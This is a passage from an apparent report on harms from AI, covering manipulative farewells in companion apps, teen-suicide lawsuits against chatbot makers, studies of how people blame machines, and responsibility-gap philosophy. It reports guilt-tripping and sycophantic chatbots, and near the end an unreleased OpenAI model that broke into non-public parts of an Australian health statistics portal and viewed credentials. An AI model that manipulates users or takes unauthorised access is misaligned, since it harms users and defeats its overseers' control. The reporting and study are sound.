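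Losing an AI companion differs from losing a spouse to death because a company usually chooses to end the bond, though it may have decent reasons. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in late 2025, after parents had sued it. Some teenagers presumably lost a companion through a measure meant to protect them. Companies can also withdraw assistants. Manoli and colleagues note that when OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model in August 2025, so many users complained that the company temporarily restored it.

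Companion apps can also pressure users who try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and colleagues (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps and found that around four in ten drew a manipulative reply, such as a complaint that the user was leaving too soon, an appeal to guilt or a hint about something the user would miss. They then reproduced these replies in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The replies increased users' activity after saying goodbye, such as sending messages, by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity explained the increase better than enjoyment did.

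A few extra messages do little harm, if any. The result is still informative because the participants had only just met the chatbot. Someone who has confided in an app for a year might find its attempts to make them feel guilty much harder to ignore, or might have learned to laugh at them, and we can't tell which from the experiments. One of the six apps, which is meant to improve wellbeing, showed none of this behaviour, so companion apps don't have to work this way.

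### The Garcia and Raine cases

The most serious claims of harm from companionship come from lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers. The following account of the chatbots' role in these deaths is based on the families' allegations, which no court has found to be true.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google that October in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She alleged that he had formed a deep relationship with the app's chatbots and withdrawn from his family, according to *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026). She also alleged that the company lacked proper safety measures and didn't respond adequately when he wrote about harming himself. According to court documents, he was exchanging messages with a bot just before he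 died, and it encouraged him to "come home" to it.

In January 2026, the parties told the court they had agreed "in principle" to settle, as Gulf News reported in *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide*. They didn't disclose the terms. A settlement does not establish whether the chatbot contributed to the death. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI entered bankruptcy proceedings in October 2026 and said it was looking for a buyer.

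Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* reports both sides' claims. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon started telling it about suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that it encouraged him to kill himself and gave him instructions. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and blames his "misuse" of it, which the company says broke its terms. It also says that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, that by his own account people he turned to had ignored him, and that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively. The conversations OpenAI submitted are under seal, so outsiders can't check this.

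At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that *Raine v. OpenAI* be coordinated with about a dozen similar cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service, a question that affects which liability rules apply.

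OpenAI's point about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts is relevant to what might have happened to him without the chatbot. It isn't a complete answer, because a chatbot can still increase the danger to someone already at risk, and we expect a friend who knows of the danger to take more care. But it does show why we can't work out how often chatbots cause suicides just by counting deaths among users. If a chatbot had 100 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 would die by suicide in a year anyway, 10,000 of its users would die that year even if it had no effect on any of them. Some of them would have confided in it. Researchers would need to know whether the rate among users is higher than it would otherwise have been, and even that would give only the net effect, which could leave out some people a chatbot had saved and some it had harmed.

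### People who offer false care

People were harming one another through false or one-sided affection long before chatbots. A seducer who wants a rich widow's money knows what love would look like and fakes it to hide his motive. When a widower uses a companion app, the program produces the affectionate words, but if anyone is after his money, it is the company. He would find no greedy motive hidden in the app, because that motive is in the company's business plan.

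A cult leader cuts followers off from their families and gives them a doctrine that explains everything. He normally needs other followers to keep doubters in line. A chatbot talks to one person at a time and often has no doctrine of its own, but Fang and colleagues cite research showing that chatbots tend to echo a user's beliefs rather than tell the truth. The chatbot may therefore encourage a doctrine that the user supplied. One of the suits against OpenAI alleges something closer to what a cult leader does. It says that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor to a 15-year-old Lebanese boy and introduced dark ideas that he had not asked about.

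Much of what Garcia and the Raines allege resembles neglect by a carer. A carer who chats pleasantly to a patient and never calls a doctor does harm by failing to act. This is a wrong only if the carer had a duty to act, and a stranger on a bus who heard the same confidences might have had a much weaker duty. A company that sells companionship to lonely people has arguably taken on part of a carer's role, although it may deny this in its terms.

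Attachment to a celebrity is one-sided without anyone being at fault. Fans may grieve for years after the death of a singer who never knew they existed. The Replika users' grief is similar, but a companion app, unlike a singer, asks each user how he slept. The app replies as attentively as a friend, yet it is as unaware of the user as the singer was of her fans. This combination may seem like something only a machine could offer.

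People could also cause this kind of harm. A firm might sell lonely customers a pen friend called Anna, who does not exist. Twelve employees, working in shifts from a file of notes, answer every letter warmly in her name, but none of them cares about any customer or remembers one from week to week. A widower who found out would feel cheated, and it wouldn't comfort him much to hear that none of the twelve had wished him ill. A companion app that deceived him in the same way would do him the same kind of harm. The firm's deception is arguably worse than the usual app's, since he thought Anna was a person, whereas app users generally know they are talking to a program.

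### Whether betrayal needs loyalty

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting someone from merely relying on them. Her example is Kant's neighbours, who could tell the time by his daily walk. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. The widower seems to do more than rely on the app when he confides in it after it prompts him to, so the question is whether there is anything there that can betray him.

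People can betray someone without ever having been loyal to them, so the app's lack of loyalty does not by itself rule out betrayal. Suppose an undercover police officer joins a group of activists and lives for five years as one member's partner. He never meant to stand by her, yet she would say that he had betrayed her, and most of us would agree. He owed her loyalty because he had led her to count on it.

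Today's chatbots probably can't owe anyone anything, so they can fail a user, as a bridge might, but can't betray him. Semler thinks a machine could have duties without having feelings, and such a machine could betray a user without ever having been attached to him.

The activist also has a complaint against the police force that employed the officer and sent him. The company behind the widower's app is in the same position as the force. If it sold him a companion to confide in and then used what he confided to keep him paying, it betrayed him through the app. If it went bankrupt and gave him three months' notice, he suffered a loss but was hardly betrayed.

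He knows that the app is a program, and people already discount sympathy when they think a machine wrote it, so it is less obvious what the company would be deceiving him about. But he may be wrong about whose interests the app's replies serve. When it suggests talking a little longer, he may assume that this is meant to be good for him. If the company trained the app to lengthen conversations, his assumption is false, and the company is responsible for the false impression even if no employee lied to him.

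Employees might have written the guilt-laden farewells, in which case the company is directly manipulating its users. Or training might have rewarded long conversations, and the program might have learned to use guilt to prolong them, like the agent that harassed customers to reduce cancellations. Or the program might only be imitating characters in stories, who often beg each other not to leave, and the company might never have checked. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer involved in the suits against OpenAI, blames the company's "deliberate design decisions" that put emotional intimacy ahead of safety, rather than any malice in the program.

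The formal test of intention could help here. Researchers could tell an app that the user is only going to make tea and will be back in five minutes, and see whether it still tries to make the user feel guilty. If it doesn't, the app was probably using guilt to keep the user from leaving. Finding out whether anyone at the company wanted this would still require the company's records of how it trained the app and what it knew about the results.

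## How onlookers judge harm done by machines

Someone who reads about the widower's app in a newspaper won't have seen the company's training records, but will probably still decide whether to blame the company, the program or both. Psychologists study such judgements by giving people the same story with either a person or a machine causing the harm. In some experiments people blame the machine less than the person, and in others they blame it as much or more.

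### How people normally assign blame

An onlooker who hears that a nurse gave a patient ten times the right dose will usually want to know more before blaming the nurse. The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleagues describe blame as the result of a series of questions, which go roughly like this:

1. Did the nurse cause the injury?
2. Did the nurse mean to cause it?
3. If so, was there a good reason?
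4. If not, should the nurse have foreseen the injury, and could the nurse have prevented it?

Onlookers need less information to judge that an act was wrong than to judge that someone deserves blame for it, and the two judgements can differ. For example, a ship's captain who floods a compartment with one sailor inside, because the ship would otherwise sink with everyone aboard, may do something wrong without deserving blame.

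People could treat a machine differently at any of these steps. They might doubt that it can intend anything, refuse to accept its reasons, or decide that whoever installed it was the real cause of the harm.

### The Knobe effect

People's judgments about whether someone acted intentionally depend partly on whether they approve of the result, a pattern known as the Knobe effect. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit, and the programme harms the environment. 82% of people said he harmed it intentionally. Other people heard the same story with "help" in place of "harm", and only 23% said he helped the environment intentionally.

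The chairman intends neither result under the formal test of intention, because he would have started the programme even if the environment's fate had already been settled. Philosophers disagree about why people answer differently. People may be expressing disapproval, or they may think that someone who ignores a strong reason against an act has chosen its bad effects. Either way, a participant who says that a robot hurt someone "intentionally" may not be making a claim about the robot's aims.

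To test whether the effect extends to machines, researchers would need four versions of the story, with either a person or a machine in charge and either a harmful or a helpful side effect. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) used a similar story, in which a farm's new fertiliser pollutes the groundwater, and put an employee, a company or a robot in charge. But no version had a helpful side effect, so the experiment can't show whether people judge harmful and helpful side effects differently.

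*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) provides indirect evidence. Participants rated discrimination by an algorithm as less intentional than discrimination by a person (54 against 75 out of 100), and gave a company less credit when an algorithm rather than its staff had reduced inequality. If people see less intention in a machine whether it does harm or good, the Knobe effect could be as large for machines as for people. For example, if 60% said that a machine had harmed the environment intentionally and 1% said that it had helped intentionally, the gap would be 59 points, the same as for the chairman.

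### Outrage at a prejudiced algorithm

In Bigman and colleagues' main experiment, participants read about an audit that found a software company hired almost no women because women got low ratings in the first screening of applications. Some participants read that a human resources specialist gave the ratings, and others that a self-learning algorithm did. Among the 770 people in the analysis, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. Participants also saw less prejudice behind the algorithm's ratings, and this statistically accounted for the whole difference in outrage.

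The first 240 participants had not shown a significant difference in outrage, so the researchers recruited more. Adding people after seeing a disappointing result makes a false positive more likely. However, the effect seems to be real but small. The researchers publicly registered the extension, and found the effect again in five further studies of discrimination by race, age or sex. The largest of these, with about 1,500 people in the UK, found a difference of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.42 in the main experiment.

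To test whether perceived prejudice causes the outrage, Bigman and colleagues told some participants about the company whose programmers had written the algorithm. Outrage averaged 5.83 out of 7 when the company was known for hostility to women and 4.96 when it was known for treating them well. The first figure is almost the same as the 5.85 for a human culprit. People apparently hold the attitudes of a program's makers against the program, though some participants may just have been angry with the company.

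Ignorance about software doesn't seem to explain why people react more mildly to harm done by an algorithm. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew most about AI showed the largest difference between their outrage at a human and their outrage at an algorithm.

Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson (2022) report the opposite in *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*. In four studies with 1,252 participants, people thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a person who had done the same thing. Bigman worked on both projects, so the conflicting results don't come from rival laboratories. The perception may depend on how the story was worded, or on what participants had recently heard about biased software.

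### Judging people by intentions and machines by outcomes

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues compared how 5,904 people in the US judged humans and machines in dozens of stories. They conclude that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Participants judged a self-driving car more harshly than a human driver after an accident, but a person more harshly than a machine for unfair decisions about jobs or university places.

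They also fitted equations to more than 27,000 responses, with wrongness, harm and intention each on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the constant terms, the equations are approximately:

wrongness of a person's act = 0.18 × harm − 0.16 × intention + 0.51 × harm × intention

wrongness of a machine's act = 0.35 × harm − 0.17 × intention + 0.30 × harm × intention

The last term in each equation makes harm count for more when it also seems intended, and it is much larger for people. To see what this implies, suppose that an accident scores 0.1 for intention and a deliberate act 0.9, and that mild harm scores 0.2 and serious harm 0.8:

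| Change to the story | Added wrongness for a person | Added wrongness for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm turns out to be deliberate, not accidental | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| An accident does serious harm instead of mild harm | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| A deliberate act does serious harm instead of mild harm | 0.38 | 0.37 |

The first two rows support the conclusion, but the third shows that it is too simple. When an act seems deliberate, the outcome matters about as much for a person as for a machine. Intention alone explained at most 2% of the variation in judgements of either people or machines, while harm alone explained over 40%. People still consider the outcome when they judge another person, and mainly use intention to decide how much it should count.

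Hidalgo and colleagues admit that the equations rest on a "heroic assumption". The equations treat harm and intention as independent facts about each story, but participants' ratings of both changed when a machine replaced the person. So the figures describe a pattern in the answers and can't prove that people reason this way.

### When there is also a person to blame

In Stuart and Kneer's study, the robot on the potato farm had an owner, which may have affected how people judged it. Each of the 513 American participants read one of twelve versions of the story. The culprit, always called Jarvis, either knew or didn't know that the fertiliser would pollute the water. Then either heavy rain made the pollution harmless or a drought left many local people seriously ill.

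Participants judged how wrong the act was mainly by whether Jarvis knew, and hardly at all by whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. They were as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the employee did, even when they could have chosen the more cautious "had information". They blamed the company about as much as the employee, but when people fell ill, they blamed the robot less than either.

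More strangely, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are victims, people look for a human who is really responsible instead of the robot. This is plausible, but they didn't ask how much participants blamed the farm's owners. The result may also be due to chance, since each version had only about 43 participants and the difference was barely significant even where the robot knew about the pollution.

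In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) asked about the person who deploys the machine. They gave 307 people in the US, Japan and Germany a story based on a thought experiment by Robert Sparrow. In the story, a general sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot, either an experienced human or an AI system, bombs surrendering soldiers.

In all three countries, participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong whether a human or an AI was flying. They held the human pilot more morally responsible than the AI, by 0.62 standard deviations in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. They also held the general more responsible when he sent the AI rather than the human, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations. The average responsibility assigned to the general and the pilot hardly changed.

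Participants rated the general and the pilot on separate scales, so they could give both the maximum rating. The result therefore suggests that people actually shift responsibility from the machine to its commander. Hidalgo and colleagues likewise found that people tend to hold those higher up responsible for work delegated to AI.

But the general who sent the AI was rated less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb. People may therefore be blamed less for a killing if they send a machine than if they do it themselves. Kneer and Christen also cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. That seems to conflict with the general's higher rating for sending an AI rather than a person, though deciding on a punishment isn't the same as rating responsibility.

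On average, participants put the AI pilot above the middle of the scale, so they did not find the idea of a responsible machine absurd. In Japan, the difference from the middle was not statistically significant.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

People might blame a machine more if they think it has a mind, meaning it can plan and perhaps feel. An early study by Shank and DeSanti asked participants about seven real incidents, such as software rejecting passport photos of Asian people because it wrongly classified their eyes as closed. Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, report that explaining the algorithm led people to see more of a mind in the AI, and that people who saw more of a mind judged its actions to be more intentional and more wrong.

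*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) tested whether seeing a mind in an AI makes people blame it more and others less. In the first of three studies, 180 people divided responsibility for incidents like these among the AI, its programmers, the company and the government. The AI received 8% on average. People who saw more of a mind in it gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one, but this was only a correlation.

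In the second study, Joo described the AI to some participants as if it were human, with a name, a height, a dog and a favourite film, while others read about an ordinary program. The human description raised blame for the AI from 2.4 to 3.0 out of 7. It didn't reduce blame for anyone else, and the company's rating rose from 5.6 to 6.0, though not significantly.

In the third study, 101 people read about an AI that had shown violent cartoons to a three-year-old. They again had to divide 100%, this time with the company's AI management team as a further candidate. Some participants read that the AI was called Tony, could make intentional decisions and liked playing the guitar:

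| | Ordinary program | Tony |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| AI management team | 31.0% | 30.1% |
| Programmer | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 11.2% | 11.1% |

This looks like scapegoating, but the method makes it hard to tell. When the shares must add up to 100%, anyone who gives Tony more has to give somebody else less. The company's share fell only in the two studies with this rule. In the third study, the AI's larger share and the company's smaller one were significant by a one-tailed test, which counts only evidence in the predicted direction, but neither would be significant by the usual two-tailed test.

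Joo provides moderate evidence that seeing a mind in an AI increases blame for the AI, and weak evidence that it reduces blame for the company. Even Tony received less than half as much blame as the company. Giroux and colleagues report that, in other experiments, people blamed a human less for deciding jointly with an AI than for deciding alone. People may shift blame more readily to an AI that shares in a decision than to one that is a company's product.

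### Why the results conflict

People judge machines more harshly than humans in some experiments that use the trolley problem. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, told 195 students about a railway worker or an AI program that could divert a trolley from five people towards one. Whether or not the trolley was diverted, the students blamed the AI more, rating its blame at 44 out of 100 compared with 32 for the worker. In a second experiment, the worker or the AI could stop the trolley by pushing someone off a footbridge. Students' judgements then depended on whether the agent pushed the person, and not on whether the agent was a human or an AI.

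Zhang and colleagues think the footbridge case provokes an emotional reaction that overrides other considerations, while the ordinary trolley case leaves people calm enough to think about who is deciding. This is possible, but the two cases differ in many other ways. Earlier trolley experiments also produced different results from theirs. Malle and colleagues found that people blamed a person much more for diverting the trolley than for doing nothing, but blamed a robot almost equally for both. Komatsu and colleagues found no difference between humans and robots. When Hidalgo and colleagues repeated Malle's experiment with 200 people, they found only a slight, statistically insignificant difference in the same direction.

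The studies disagree partly because they ask different questions. Stuart and Kneer, Kneer and Christen, and Zhang and colleagues all found little or no difference in how wrong an act seemed when a human or a machine did it, even though participants assigned the two different degrees of blame or responsibility. Hidalgo and colleagues did find differences in wrongness, so this can't be the whole explanation. But most participants seem to agree that bombing prisoners is wrong whether a human or a machine is flying the plane, and to disagree about how much blame or responsibility the pilot bears.

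Several other explanations are available, and researchers have tested some much better than others:

| Possible explanation | Best evidence | How well tested |
|---|---|---|
| The machine seems to lack a bad motive | Outrage depended on who had programmed the algorithm (Bigman and colleagues) | Fairly well |
| The machine seems to have a mind | A human description raised blame for the AI (Joo) | Fairly well, in small samples |
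| The type of harm | People judged machines more harshly for accidents and humans for unfairness (Hidalgo and colleagues) | Only by comparing different stories |
| The severity of the harm | People blamed the robot less when there were victims (Stuart and Kneer) | Hardly at all |
| A human is also available to blame | People held the general more responsible for an AI pilot (Kneer and Christen) | Not directly |

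When people judge machines differently from humans, whether the harm looks deliberate seems to matter more than whether it is physical. In Hidalgo and colleagues' stories, the physical harms were mostly accidents, while an unfair decision about a job tends to look deliberate. Killing surrendering soldiers is both physical and deliberate, and people held the human more responsible for it than the machine. When researchers took 18 stories of harm, unfairness, betrayal and other human wrongdoing and made the culprits artificial, people blamed the machines less than the humans for every type of wrongdoing.

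That can't explain the trolley results, since whoever diverts the trolley does so on purpose and for a good reason. Malle and colleagues suggest that people may be less willing to accept a robot's justification than a person's. We can sympathise with a worker who couldn't bring himself to pull the lever, but we can't excuse a program for the same reason.

The last explanation is that people overlook a machine because they have found someone better to blame. None of these experiments has tested this by removing the human. Researchers could keep the AI pilot and the bombing the same, and vary whether a general sent the aircraft, whether he had warnings about it, or whether he had died years earlier. If the explanation is right, people should blame the AI most when there is nobody else to blame.

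### What people's judgements can show

A score of 5 out of 7 for a robot may not mean the same as a 5 for a person. A participant might give a robot a 5 to mean that it was faulty and should be switched off. Kneer and Christen tried to reduce this confusion by asking about causal responsibility first, and participants answered the two questions differently. But nobody in these experiments had to act on a judgement, for instance by deciding whether to fine a company or dismiss an employee.

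Most of the evidence also predates ChatGPT. Joo collected her data in early 2022, and most of the other experiments are older. People who now talk to chatbots every day may see more of a mind in them and so blame them more, or may have learned to see them as unreliable products.

A robot is not blameworthy just because everyone blames it, any more than a pig was guilty because a medieval court put it on trial. Whether a machine can deserve blame depends on whether it can have duties, and a survey can't settle that. Similarly, a company that respondents assign little blame may still have failed to take proper care.

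Onlookers' judgements still affect what happens to victims and culprits, because some onlookers are jurors, customers or voters. In another experiment, Bigman and colleagues found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination when it was caused by an algorithm. A woman denied a job this way is as badly off as if a manager had rejected her, but she may find it harder to persuade a jury. A company could also exploit this by presenting a decision as the algorithm's own, even if its managers knew that the algorithm was marking women down.

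## Who answers for harm done by a machine

When a company's managers know that its algorithm is marking women down, somebody can answer for the harm, even if the company hides who that is. Some philosophers think that in other cases nobody is answerable, even if everyone is honest about what happened. They use the term "responsibility gap" for harm by an artificial agent for which nobody seems fairly answerable.

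### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts with how people normally divide responsibility between makers and users. If a candle burns down a house during ordinary use, we hold its owner responsible. If the candle explodes, we hold the manufacturer responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode and the owner couldn't have guarded against it. Whoever had control is responsible, and a manufacturer passes control to the user by providing an operating manual that explains what the device will do.

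A machine that learns does things that are in no manual. Matthias imagines a robot dog that adjusts its walk to save battery power. It discovers that galloping is efficient, gallops around the flat and injures a child. The manufacturer never programmed it to gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. His argument, which Robert Sparrow later applied to weapons, goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
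2. The makers and users of a learning machine sometimes had neither control nor foresight.
3. Nobody can fairly blame the machine.
4. So some of the harm that learning machines do is harm for which we can't fairly blame anyone.

The claim about makers and users depends on how engineers build these systems. Programmers can check each line of a program they wrote themselves, but what a neural network has learned is spread across a huge set of numbers, so engineers mostly have to test it and watch what it does. A network that keeps learning after it is sold must make some mistakes, because it learns by trying things out. Matthias concludes that such errors are a feature of the system and not a programmer's slip. Researchers have since learned to find and change persona directions, so networks are no longer quite the black boxes he describes. These changes can make a model less malicious in general,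 but its makers still can't predict what it will do on a particular occasion.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) makes the fullest case against blaming the machine. He thinks that holding something responsible means thinking it could deserve punishment, and that only a being that can suffer can be punished. By that standard, we could punish a robot only if we could also feel sorry for it on learning it was innocent. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to bear full responsibility.

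The comparison also suggests a reply to Sparrow: when a child soldier kills a villager, most of us still blame someone, namely the commander who gave the child a gun. Sparrow could answer that the commander is to blame for using a child soldier, but that nobody has yet answered for the villager's death. Much of the debate is about whether a person who is to blame for taking a risk is also to blame for the harm that results.

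### Blame for taking the risk

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, thinks that people can be responsible for harm they didn't foresee. In one of her examples, a care home uses lifting robots that adapt to each resident. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and for no discernible reason the robot pulls too hard and wrenches his shoulders. Nobody could have predicted this combination of events. Porter denies that blame always requires control and knowledge of the immediate cause of a harm. She holds responsible the people who delegated the lifting to a robot, whether they designed it, approved it or used it in the home. They are also to blame if they were negligent, or if the purpose of using the robot didn't justify exposing Tom to the risk.

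Matthias argues in a footnote that we can't use statistics to decide who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that any particular lift will. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Suppose a hospital's dosing program gives a million doses a year, and tests suggest that about five will be dangerous. The hospital can't know which patients will be hurt, but it knows there will be about five. We blame someone who fires into a crowd even though he doesn't know whom he will hit either. If the hospital had no good reason to use the program, it would be to blame for all five injuries.

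But the hospital may have a very good reason. Suppose nurses giving the same million doses would make 50 dangerous errors, 30 of them through carelessness, and that the hospital and the manufacturer have taken every reasonable precaution with the program:

| Who sets the dose | Dangerous doses | Somebody was careless | Nobody was at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Program | 5 | 0 | 5 |

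The share of errors for which nobody is at fault rises from 40% with the nurses to 100% with the program, but the number of faultless injuries falls from 20 to five. Even a patient who cared about having someone to blame would be wise to choose the program. Porter's reply therefore leaves some gaps, but those that remain after careful people have taken a justified risk may be worth accepting.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever the robots do. This would also mean that a person can be responsible for something they don't control. Victims would have someone to question, but it is less clear that they would have someone to blame. When a minister resigns over an official's mistake, for example, the minister answers for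 it, but nobody thinks the minister made it.

Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can solve the problem of who answers for harm done by autonomous weapons. He challenges an assumption behind the problem, that responsibility must rest on one person who had enough control alone. A general, a planner and a technician could each answer for part of the harm, even if none of them had enough control to answer for all of it.

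### Companies as a precedent

Responsibility was hard to assign long before there were learning machines. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List discusses the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987 and killed almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company's safety procedures were terrible, but the courts held nobody responsible to the extent the disaster seemed to demand. They were looking for individuals at fault, and the sloppiness ran through the whole company.

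This precedent is compatible with all the premises of the argument and counts only against the claim that the gap is new. The two cases also differ somewhat. Many people in the ferry company could have done their jobs better, but no one person's share of the fault seemed large enough. In the case of the robot dog, there may have been no fault at all. List notes a related difference, that people make up a company but only cause a machine to exist.

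List's own solution is to hold the company itself responsible, and he thinks that we could in principle do the same with a machine. He therefore denies that machines can never be blamed. He doesn't argue that we should blame them just because it would fill a gap, since a hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does merely because nobody else is. He thinks an agent is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

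- It can judge whether its options are right or wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgements.
- It has the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to it.
- It has control over which option it takes.

A company can meet these conditions through its procedures, such as an ethics committee with the power to stop a project. List sees no reason why an electronic system couldn't meet them too, though he doesn't claim that any existing machine does. Unlike Sparrow, he doesn't require the ability to suffer. List's conditions look sufficient if blame is mainly a demand that wrongdoers justify themselves, but they aren't sufficient if blame is mainly a wish that wrongdoers suffer for what they did. On the second view, it would be hard to blame a company too.

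List also proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on full responsibility, with assets or insurance to pay for any harm. This rule is meant to stop people escaping liability by claiming that "the algorithm did it".

For now, accountability for harm done by a machine would have to depend almost entirely on the transfer of liability. Today's language models can discuss right and wrong at length, but Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's description of itself can be a poor guide to how it behaves. A responsible agent also has to remain available to answer for what it did. OpenAI deactivated the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, and even METR's investigators could not question it afterwards. A company can also be wound up, but usually not by people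 expected to help investigate it.

### Wanting someone to be punished

In *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, Danaher distinguishes paying a victim from punishing a culprit. An insurance fund can pay the patient with damaged kidneys even if nobody did wrong, but punishment requires somebody who deserves it. Danaher argues that as robots do more of our work, they will cause more of our injuries. People will look for a culprit to punish and often won't find one who deserves it, because the robot has no guilty mind and its makers neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the danger.

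Danaher assumes that people deserve this kind of punishment only for harm they cause intentionally, recklessly or through gross negligence, not through ordinary carelessness. So the makers of Tom's lifting robot might be blameworthy in Porter's sense without deserving prison. Large teams make the problem worse because each programmer's share of any blame may be tiny.

His evidence that people want retribution is mostly psychological. In experiments, people will pay to punish someone who breaks a group's rules, and they base the punishment more on how blameworthy the person was than on how well it would deter others. Fining companies doesn't seem to satisfy people's desire for retribution. After the financial crisis of 2008, many people wanted individual bankers punished as well as their banks.

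A believer in retribution could object that if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping it, so there is no gap. Danaher accepts that nobody is escaping deserved punishment. The gap he describes is between people's desire to punish and the lack of anyone who deserves it. He worries that people who can't satisfy that desire might pick a scapegoat, or lose faith in the courts and take revenge themselves. Companies could also exploit the way people assign blame. Danaher cites a study in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it seemed more autonomous and less when it explained what it was doing. A manufacturer might therefore prefer a robot that seems autonomous and doesn't explain its actions.

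One remedy would be to make senior managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. Danaher is wary of this because the Allies executed the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita for his soldiers' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he had allegedly not known about them. Punishing a company director would be somewhat fairer if the director had accepted this responsibility in advance, but such an arrangement might also discourage people from building machines that save lives.

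*Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020) argues against the wish for retribution. It classes retributive intuitions with other deontological ones, roughly those that some things are right or wrong whatever their consequences, and applies a general argument against trusting them. If this argument succeeds, an unsatisfied wish for punishment is not a moral loss. But jurors and voters would still have the wish, and in surveys people usually hold somebody responsible, including the general who sent an AI pilot. The greater practical danger may therefore be that they punish the wrong person rather than nobody.

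### Guilt, apology and forgiveness

A victim might want things other than punishment. Suppose the tired nurse admits to the patient that he misplaced the decimal point and explains how it happened. He is plainly distressed, offers to help with whatever the patient needs, and promises to check every dose twice from now on. The patient can accept this or not, and may eventually forgive him.

Some of this is possible even when nobody is to blame. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander doesn't feel, and we would think less of him if he got over it too easily. The child's parents might want to hear from him, even if they know he could have done nothing. For him, the injury will always be something that he did. The debate about responsibility gaps tends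 to overlook this, because it treats faultless accidents as leaving nobody to answer for the harm, whether a person or a machine caused them.

The dosing program can print an apology, but if it feels nothing, the apology expresses no regret. The patient also cannot forgive the program in the usual sense, because forgiving means giving up resentment that one was entitled to feel, and if the program never wronged the patient, there is nothing to forgive. The patient can only stop being angry. This may be a relief for some patients. Applicants rejected by an algorithm brooded less than those rejected by a person, and a victim with nobody to forgive is also spared the pressure to forgive.

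A company can supply part of what is missing by finding out what happened, paying for treatment and changing its procedures. An engineer who worked on the program might feel something like the lorry driver's regret, but may never have heard of the patient and is one of hundreds who worked on it. The company's promise to change may be worth more than the nurse's, because the company can correct the program in every hospital. Its apology is usually worth less as an expression of feeling, because lawyers may have written it and the person who reads it out may have had nothing to do with the injury.

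### OpenAI's testimony in Sydney

OpenAI publicly apologised for its agent on 6 October 2026, when its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before an Australian parliamentary inquiry. In June, one of the company's unreleased models had been looking for figures on public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, the model had trouble finding them and took steps that nobody had authorised. It got into non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, where it ran commands, looked at internal files and credentials, and saved files of its own. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

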